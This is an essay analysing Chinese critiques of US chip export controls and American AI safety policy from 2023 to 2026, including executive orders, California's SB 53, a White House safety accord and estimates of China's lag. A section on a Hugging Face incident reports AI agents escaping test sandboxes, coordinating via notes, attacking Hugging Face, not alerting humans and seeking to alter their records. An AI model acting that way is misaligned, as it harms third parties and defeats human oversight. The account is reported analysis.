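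The researcher Zilan Qian turned this into advice for people who work on AI safety in her essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'*. This account relies on the summary of her essay in Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a published reply that disagrees with her. According to that summary, Qian argues that Americans who describe chip controls as AI safety damage the cause of safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who share their work on export controls with Chinese people and expect their support, reasoning that everyone wants to avoid extinction and that the controls make it less likely. Qian answers with a saying, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position. She also argues that a country the United States has just hurt will be less willing to take American advice on safety.

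The reply is that much of this is fair criticism of how Americans talk, but that powerful AI is less dangerous when fewer people control it, and chip controls keep the number down. People in different countries can agree on that and still disagree about who the few should be. Different organisations can also pursue containment and cooperation at the same time. The US government can work on controls while groups such as METR, which evaluates AI systems, talk to Chinese developers. The comparison is with nuclear policy, where countries try to stop the spread of weapons and still cooperate on reactor safety and waste.

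It then concedes that current models seem well below the point of danger, so preventing Chinese companies from training frontier models unnecessarily hampers cooperation. It suggests that the United States could ban chip sales but let Chinese companies rent computing power, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The November 2026 rule on remote access goes in the opposite direction.

The reply defends chip controls as a way to limit how many people hold powerful AI. It does not claim that American developers will use the extra time for alignment, so the racing complaint doesn't refute it directly. But a small group is safer than a large one only if its members are reasonably careful, and the reply does not discuss how careful American developers are.

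### Racing

ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translates an early Chinese response to the buying-time argument, a WeChat article about Amodei's interview with ChinaTalk. The article reports his view that a larger American lead gives the United States more time to refine and regulate its technology, then comments in brackets that this "subtly shifts responsibility for AI safety risks onto China". The writer seems to object that if the Americans run out of time, China gets blamed for catching up, even though American companies chose their own speed. The writer does not question whether Americans would use the time well.

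Other critics doubted that the controls would gain the United States any time. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* presents a Chinese engineer's answer to Amodei's 2025 essay on DeepSeek, and reports that many engineers thought Amodei was partly right but had left out important facts. The technology analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times in September 2026 that the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress. These critics dispute the first two premises of the buying-time argument. Their position is in tension with the racing complaint, because controls that do not slow China give the United States no extra time to misuse.

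Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, comes closer to the racing complaint than any other critic of Amodei's September essay. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes him on American politicians who worry that slowing down or regulating would let China catch up faster. As a result, Xin says, they focus more on containing China, and safety, governance and long-term risks are "in danger of being pushed aside". The day before, Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

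Xin is talking about political attention, and he does not mention months gained from chip controls. His observation could support Amodei's argument. If politicians neglect safety because they fear a close rival, a larger US lead should reduce that fear and leave more room for safety. Xin's point counts against chip controls only if the fear stays as strong when the lead grows, or if campaigning for the controls helps keep it strong. Both are plausible, because officials who have spent years warning that China is about to catch up may find it hard to say that there is now time to spare.

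Xiao Qian made the two parts of the racing complaint in separate essays, seven months apart. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025) describes the Trump administration's removal of Biden-era rules and its July 2025 Action Plan as a shift toward "permissionless innovation", which puts technological progress ahead of precautionary oversight. The essay covers data centres, energy and domestic chip factories, but it does not discuss alignment or chip controls as a way to buy time. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, from April 2026, says that Washington had moved from a primary focus on AI safety to strategic competition, and that slowing competitors was becoming as important to it as staying ahead. Together, the essays describe a government that slows its rival while removing restraints at home, but Xiao does not conclude that the United States is wasting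 the time it gains.

Huang Jingyang, an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, focuses on the companies. His interview with the magazine Beijing Cultural Review appears in Huxiu's *高市早苗顶回特朗普的一句话, 暴露美安全叙事最心虚的一环* (2026). He thinks Amodei and Altman have long believed that AI could escape human control and that people like themselves, who understand the technology and have high morals, should be in charge of it. In his view, they have therefore tried to reach the most advanced systems first, which makes a sincere fear of AI a reason to race. Huxiu's summary of the interview adds that frontier developers keep training and releasing new models while calling for a slowdown.

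Chinese outlets took two of the sharpest challenges to the companies from Americans. Guancha quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are free to slow down by themselves if they really think their models are dangerous. The Phoenix AI Institute repeats a test from Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson. Anthropic would show that it was really slowing down if it postponed its stock market listing or announced six months without pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Otherwise, the institute concludes, the call for a slowdown might just be leading companies protecting their position. The test is crude, since a company can slow down in other ways, but outsiders could check whether Anthropic had met it.

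Another, broader explanation is that American capitalism is to blame. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* introduces a translated essay from Beijing Cultural Review that contrasts DeepSeek's rise with a world AI industry long dominated by "monopolistic" American technology capital. The newsletter that published the translation considers some of the essay's comparisons "overly crude" and has warned elsewhere that Chinese thinkers misread American technology strategy.

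### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Its researchers had set about 1,200 agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit real software vulnerabilities. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible. The agents, which OpenAI had made very persistent, escaped their closed environments, left notes for one another and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. None of the agents alerted a human, and at least a fifth showed interest in altering the records of what they had done. ChinaTalk's account draws on OpenAI's report and on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, both from August 26.

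The Hugging Face attack was a strong example for critics who think American companies race ahead of their own safety work, but much of the Chinese coverage focused on the role of a Chinese model. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, their safeguards blocked the material, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control and about Hugging Face turning to China for help. Xinhua, the state news agency, exaggerated when it wrote that the Chinese model had saved the day. Hugging Face's head of machine learning credited GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack quickly, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided much defence while the attack was happening.

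Chinese security specialists were more interested in the agents. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, said that a human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, while an agent can fail ten thousand times and succeed on the last attempt. He wanted hard limits on how long agents run and what they can reach, and he rejected the idea that the main lesson was that Chinese models are superior. Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, recommended treating every agent as a possible insider threat. Science and Technology Daily reported the affair in strong but neutral language and proposed no policy.

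As ChinaTalk describes it, none of this coverage argues that a company with a lead over China had failed to use that lead for safety. The incident alone does not prove that argument either. It shows that OpenAI could not contain its agents in this test, but not that OpenAI had cut safety work to move faster or that more time would have prevented the escape.

An essay on August 30 from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, comes closest to an official version of the racing complaint. It argues that Anthropic has become a tool of Washington's AI arms race. It says the company wants to achieve superintelligence and put it in the hands of people the company considers morally superior, and has repeatedly overstepped the normal limits of corporate behaviour in the process. The writer accepts that Anthropic means what it says, but argues that "this very absence of self-doubt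 is the greatest danger of all."

The essay then turns to containment, accusing the United States of labelling cheaper and more open Chinese models as safety threats. It calls for a scientific definition of safety that both countries can accept, but not for American companies to slow down.

### An engineer at DeepSeek

Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model's calculations run quickly on chips. In mid-September 2026 he posted a personal essay on WeChat that got more than 100,000 views in two days. He expected AI to match his work within six months or a year. He thought that if he slacked off, or even sabotaged the training of a model, other companies would still develop their own models and end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race," he wrote (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

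The post became famous for a different passage. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply. He wrote that Anthropic controlling that technology would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The next day he added that he had not meant the essay to be about Anthropic and was only giving a personal view, according to *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (Park, 2026). By September 18 DeepSeek had neither supported the post nor asked him to remove it, and most online comments sided with him.

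Liu's complaint about Anthropic concerns who would get to use advanced AI, which doesn't quite match any of the four complaints. He describes every company as racing, including his own. He works on faster models because others will build them if he doesn't, which is close to Amodei's reason for wanting a lead. If Liu is right about the pressure, a Chinese company with a lead would probably race too.

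Zhang thinks so many Chinese critics choose the profit and containment complaints because political analysts in Beijing look at balance sheets and opinion polls to understand American executives, and often miss how strongly some of them hold their beliefs. At a machine learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, she told a Chinese attendee with years of experience around AI that Amodei believes democracies should lead in a technology this powerful, and should therefore deny chips to China. The attendee found this almost too simple to be anyone's real reason. This may also help explain why the racing complaint is rare, since a critic who thinks the talk of safety was never serious has little reason to check whether Americans spent their lead on safety.

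### The racing complaint in premises

The critics supply most of the parts of a stronger argument than any of them makes alone:

1. Chip controls give American developers a longer lead over China than they would otherwise have.
2. A longer lead makes American AI safer only if developers use part of it for safety work that they would otherwise have skipped.
3. Nothing binding makes them use it that way.
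4. The military, commercial and political rewards of leading give companies and the government reasons to use it for speed, and those reasons do not fade as the lead grows.
5. Their conduct fits those reasons, because the government has removed restraints and the companies keep training stronger models.
6. The controls therefore do little or nothing to make American AI safer.

Xiang and Qian would add that the controls also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. If that is true and the benefit is close to zero, the controls make the world less safe overall.

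This version of the argument works even if no one is lying, and even Hu accepts that Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the danger. Critics who make it also grant the first two premises of the buying-time argument, so evidence that the controls have slowed China does not rebut it.

The argument's second premise is too strong. Even without a slowdown, a longer American lead could reduce some risks if Chinese developers are less careful, as Anthropic argues, or if it keeps the most dangerous systems in fewer hands. Critics can reply that these are different defences of chip controls, and that an advocate who turns to them has given up the claim that the controls buy time for alignment.

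The critics don't offer enough evidence to get from the fifth premise to the conclusion. Companies that race with a ten-month lead might race even harder with a four-month one. To show that the controls add no safety, a critic has to show that American developers would do just as much safety work with China close behind them. Competition among American companies could be the reason they would, since it would continue however far behind China was. Li describes these rivalries in detail but uses them only to question the companies' motives.

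Even if the whole argument is right, it does not follow that selling China more chips would make anyone safer. That would depend partly on what Chinese developers did with the chips, and Liu's account of his own work is not reassuring.

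## What the US government did with the lead

Chinese critics who accuse Washington of racing point mainly to two documents: the Biden executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked, and the AI Action Plan, which his administration published six months later. The order restrained American developers less than its reputation suggests, so revoking it freed them less than the critics imply. The plan is mostly about building AI faster, but it also contains safety proposals that the critics seldom mention.

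### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its strongest provisions relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department which large training runs they were conducting or planning, how they protected those runs and the finished weights from theft, and what their red-team tests had found. In red-teaming, testers attack a system or try to misuse it to learn what harm it could do. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

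Until officials settled on a better threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. With 30,000 such chips, a training run would cross the general threshold after about three months:

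10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days

No publicly known model had used that much compute when Biden signed the order, so he was aiming at the next generation. The order's definition of a powerful model listed three dangers: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and escape from human control through deception. The last is an alignment problem, so the order did cover the risk at the centre of the buying-time argument, at least as something for companies to report on.

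The order required developers to hand over the results of the red-team tests they ran, though people often describe it as requiring safety tests. It gave no official the power to block or delay a release, so a developer could have reported an alarming result and released the model the next day. The reporting requirement was never fully in place. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

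Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders at once, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Many accounts instead credit Order 14179, which came three days later. The duty to report ended with the revocation. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body that Commerce had set up after Biden's order, survived. So did its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it had tested new models from both companies in late 2024.

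After the revocation in January 2025, the federal government depended on companies to volunteer information about what they were training and what their tests had shown. A government that wanted developers to use part of their lead for safety would need that information. The revocation did not remove any limit on the pace of AI development, because the order had not set one. Biden had not been trying to slow the industry, and six days before leaving office he signed another order offering federal land for very large AI data centres.

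### Order 14179, the Paris speech and a new name

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, declared a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance". The stated aims were human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, according to the passage reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to review every policy and rule that agencies had adopted under Biden's order, so that agencies could drop whatever conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not mention the danger of losing control of AI.

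On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building. He added that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns, but that the focus should be on opportunity. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

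The speech is much better evidence for the racing complaint than the US refusal to sign the declaration. The declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and Britain also refused to sign it, even though it had set up a government AI safety institute before the US did.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. He told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign models, and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

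The testing continued under the new name. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the centre evaluates frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers, and has examined what the models can do without their safeguards. However, the renaming shifted attention from what a model might do by itself to what people might do with it.

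### Overriding the states

With no federal safety law, states began to write their own, and the administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

Trump tried again by executive order in December. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said he had revoked his "predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them.

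A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump still needed Congress or the courts. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes his legislative framework as proposed but not enacted. According to the law firm Pillsbury, by June 2026 there was also a bipartisan draft that would have temporarily overridden some state laws. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. That law covers unfair treatment in areas such as hiring and lending, and has little to do with frontier safety.

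The administration tried to remove state AI rules before there was a federal law to replace them. It says it wants a single national standard, and companies have a fair complaint about following fifty sets of rules. But if the attempt had succeeded, American developers would have had no binding law written specifically for the dangers of frontier models. The attempt supports the Chinese argument better than the revocation of Biden's order does, though Chinese critics rarely mention it.

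### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race*, the plan that Order 14179 had called for. It opens with a statement from Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

Much of the plan aims to remove obstacles to AI. Agencies are to look for federal rules that hold back AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where some federal money goes. Officials are to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden to see whether they burden innovation. The infrastructure chapter calls for faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. The plan never suggests that the American lead might allow developers to go more slowly.

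Chinese critics who cite the title are right about the plan's main purpose. They tend to leave out the following:

- Interpretability, control and robustness. The plan acknowledges that even experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on reading a model's internal workings, keeping AI systems under control, and making them hold up against attack.
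- Model evaluation. It wants the renamed centre to test American frontier models for national security risks and Chinese models for hidden dangers. It also calls for better methods of measuring what AI can do.
- Biosecurity. Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, so that nobody can use AI to design a pathogen and then simply order the parts.
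- Chip enforcement. The plan recommends location checks on advanced chips, closer monitoring of where they end up, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

The research programme is the kind of work that advocates of buying time want, and a government that cared only about speed would probably not have proposed it. However, the plan's safety provisions are recommendations to agencies, without budgets or deadlines. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan applies mainly to the government and not to private companies. A developer could ignore all the safety provisions and still comply.

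The administration moved fastest on the parts of the AI Action Plan about growth. Alongside the plan, Trump signed three executive orders on ideological neutrality in the AI models that agencies buy, quicker approval of data centres, and exports of American AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. None covered interpretability, robustness or biosecurity. Officials expected to carry out the whole plan within six to twelve months. Halfway through that period, a House subcommittee was still considering which recommendations mattered most, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the background paper for a hearing with Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

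Model evaluation made the most visible progress of the safety provisions. The centre published its tests of DeepSeek's models about ten weeks after the plan appeared, and it kept testing American models before release. Biosecurity started badly, as officials missed the 90-day deadline that a May 2025 order had already set for revising the federal rules on screening DNA orders. It is unclear how much money has gone to the interpretability programme.

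The US government both loosened and tightened its chip controls. It reopened H20 sales to China in the same summer that the plan called for stricter enforcement, but its November 2026 rule on remote access narrowed one of the larger gaps in the controls.

### The evidence on the other side

From late 2025 on, American officials took several steps that the critics' account leaves out. The table compares each step's legal force, the danger it is meant to reduce, and whether it requires anyone to slow down.

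| Measure | Binding? | Main risk | Does it slow anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Yes, with fines | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Only if a company's own published rules call for delay |
| Order 14409 on testing before release (June 2, 2026) | No | Cyberattacks | Perhaps by up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| Directive on two Anthropic models (June 12–30, 2026) | Yes | Foreign access to powerful models | Took one company's models offline for less than three weeks |
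| White House Accord (September 29, 2026) | No | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models acting in unintended ways | No |
| Incident channel with China (September 2026) | A diplomatic promise | Confusion or escalation after an AI incident | No |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on those risks when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act,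 with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If the framework commits the company to hold back a dangerous model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing the model before then would break the law. But California cannot block a release under SB 53. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

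This comes closer to a credible commitment than anything the federal government had in force by December 2026. The weakness is that the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. A company that expects to fall behind can therefore legally lower its standards, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

**Testing before release.** In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks. The White House drafted an order on vetting such models, but Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on May 21. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he would not let the order "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed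 another one*).

Trump signed an order twelve days later, without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft. Trump had reportedly rejected that draft after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the National Security Agency run classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. If the model is capable enough, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving access to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and one clause bars using the order to create any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

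Trump's order is not that similar to Biden's, though some press accounts describe it as a return to Biden's policy. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls it "a full circle". Biden's reports were compulsory and covered several kinds of danger, including escape from human control. Trump's tests are optional and measure only hacking, so a model that deceives its developers but hacks poorly would not qualify. However, Trump's order lets officials examine the model itself before release, which Biden's reporting duty did not require.

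Developers seem to have cooperated. By early August the government had completed the voluntary framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the technology writer Alex Goryachev. Whether the framework has slowed any of them is unclear, because a company could let the government test a model while it finished its own checks, and the order doesn't affect training. A month of testing before release could still catch a dangerous flaw, but it wouldn't pause work on the next model to give alignment researchers more time.

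Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models, because "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

Ten days after that order, on June 12, the Bureau of Industry and Security went much further against a single company, directing Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls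 on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Officials acted after another company reported getting past Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic called this a narrow misunderstanding and said other models on the market could do the same things. One press report, based on a single source, suggested the government also feared that a China-linked group had used Mythos and might copy its abilities, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this issue with it. The directive is not public.

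The directive is the clearest case of the US government holding back a frontier model, so it counts against any claim that the administration would never put security ahead of speed. But it doesn't show that the government used the American lead for alignment. The directive governed who could use the models. Anthropic could still train their successors, and its American rivals could keep selling their own models.

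The episode did show that the government can take a frontier model off the market overnight under existing law. Hoefer notes that there is no published standard for when it will. He contrasts a rule that restricts a model only if it gives an adversary abilities not already available elsewhere with a broader rule that restricts any model with a sensitive ability. The broader rule might cover almost every frontier model. Without a published standard, a developer cannot tell which safety work would keep its model on the market, so the threat of another directive gives it little reason to do any particular work.

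By September 2026 several companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the heads of the leading developers were publicly backing a slowdown. On September 29 Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

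Unlike the June order, the accord explicitly covers alignment and applies during training as well as at release. It also covers models that try to preserve themselves without authorisation, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). If the companies follow the accord, outsiders will learn more about whether they take alignment seriously.

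But a company could satisfy all four layers without slowing its AI development. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding". According to its text, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

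**The channel with China.** Four days before the accord, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their governments agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

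Such a channel could be very useful if an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other and nobody knew whether a government had ordered it, but it would do nothing to prevent the attack. The nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow similarly reduced the danger of a misunderstanding, but both countries went on building missiles.

The agreement is also some evidence against the complaint that Washington cannot both restrict China's chips and expect its help with safety, since China agreed to the channel while American chip controls were still in force. But Beijing gives up very little by opening a line for emergencies. It would give up much more in a joint slowdown with inspections, and the summit produced nothing of that kind. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying afterwards that there were "no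 specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Xi was more cautious in public, saying that AI must develop under human control, though Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the visit as more pomp than substance.

### What Trump and Johnson said about China

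When the American developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, the two most powerful Republicans in Washington replied within a day or so that China made slowing down too dangerous. Trump told reporters on September 13 that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, a Wall Street Journal report (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026), describes him as defending minimal regulation by arguing that the United States must outpace China.

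House Speaker Mike Johnson took the same position that day. He warned that China "will overlap us" if the government regulated AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also wanted Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

Two days later, in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he told reporters. But he said that under a moratorium the country would lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security. He favoured independent auditors and more openness from developers, and expected Trump and Xi to make commitments to each other.

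These two positions are hard to reconcile. If a slowdown would let China overtake the United States, it would do so whether companies chose it or Congress imposed it. Johnson may have meant that companies would slow down only a little, and would speed up again if China came close. But his approach leaves the decision to each company, and one that slows down alone also loses ground to its American competitors. A law covering all of them would prevent that.

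Amodei had hoped that a longer lead would remove this objection to safety rules. Trump and Johnson both believed the United States was ahead and treated its lead as a reason to avoid restraints. Neither said how large the lead would have to be before the country could accept rules, so their reasoning supports the same policy whether the lead is ten months or three years.

That is the best evidence for the racing complaint in the public record, because it comes from the officials who make the decisions and concerns the lead itself. But it shows only the reasons they gave in public. Politicians often cite China to defend a position they hold for other reasons, such as a dislike of regulation or the wishes of donors. If that was the case here, a larger or smaller lead would not have changed their position.

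Congress followed Johnson's approach. On the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department with enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

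Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it. He objected that the board would have too much power and said he was working with senators from both parties on his own bill about catastrophic risks. He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). But Josh Hawley, another Republican, called for mandatory testing before release, also on national security grounds. When asked that day why the public should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

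The administration has a better case than that answer suggests. It had never promised to use the lead for safety. Early rules can also target the wrong thing. Biden's threshold was based on training compute, but developers have since found ways to make models more capable with less of it. Voluntary cooperation gave officials access to dangerous models within a few months, whereas a law might have taken years.

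Voluntary cooperation works best when companies have little to lose by it. They lose little by sharing a model with the government for a few weeks or hiring an auditor. But a company that gives up months of development could lose its position, and a binding rule would matter most in that case. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at the expense of their shareholders.

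Each federal measure responded to something that an American model had done or could do. The June order followed the alarm over Mythos, the directive followed a report about its safeguards, and the accord followed a summer of break-ins by AI models. There is no sign that officials first checked how far behind China was. This suggests that frightening events influenced safety policy more than the length of the lead did. That would weaken both sides' arguments, since a longer lead would not by itself have produced more safety rules, and the critics would be wrong to think that the wish to stay ahead always overrides safety.

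### Deregulation with looser chip sales

Trump's record is a poor test of the policy that Amodei and others recommend. They want strict chip controls together with safety work, preferably required by law. For most of 2025 and 2026 the administration moved away from both by removing federal reporting requirements, attacking state laws, and allowing China to buy better chips.

The combination is also a problem for the critics, who say the United States holds China back and uses the time to race. A government set on doing that would be unlikely to have licensed the H200 for sale to China. The administration seems to have wanted American companies to sell as much and build as fast as possible, without trying to maximise the time the controls bought.

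Biden's last fifteen months in office, from October 2023 to January 2025, come closer to a test. His administration tightened the chip controls and required developers to report on their largest models, but it never asked anyone to delay a model, and it left office before the reporting system was complete. So one administration can pursue strict controls and some safety oversight together. But no US government has yet required American developers by law to use part of their lead for safety, so this period doesn't show whether they would have done so with that duty and a longer lead.

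## How much time the controls have bought

How much time American developers could have misspent depends on how much the chip controls gained them. No one seems to have published an estimate of that gain in months. Researchers have estimated how far Chinese models trail American ones and how much more compute the United States has, and these estimates put rough limits on how much of the American lead the controls could explain.

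### How far behind Chinese models are

One way to measure the gap is to count the months until a Chinese model matches an American model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. On that index, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 144.9 in April 2025, and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba passed it with 145.3 in July, just over three months later. But OpenAI's o3, released on the same day as o4-mini, scored higher, at 146.8. Chinese models trailed the best American models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so a single comparison can easily be off by a few months.

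Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open models are an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, this is some evidence of a shorter gap between the countries, but the estimate compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Estimates of the lag also depend on the reference model. If a Chinese model scores between two American ones, measuring from the older, weaker one overstates the lag, and measuring from the newer, stronger one understates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines.

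CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did roughly that when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its method comes from school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models by fitting their results on 16 sets of tasks, using a scale on which a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line ran about eight months behind.

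DeepSeek's own test results made V4 look level with American models that were two months old, but its technical paper put the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Much of the disagreement is about which tests to use. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is not a neutral party, since it belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, but it finalized its list of tests before seeing any results.

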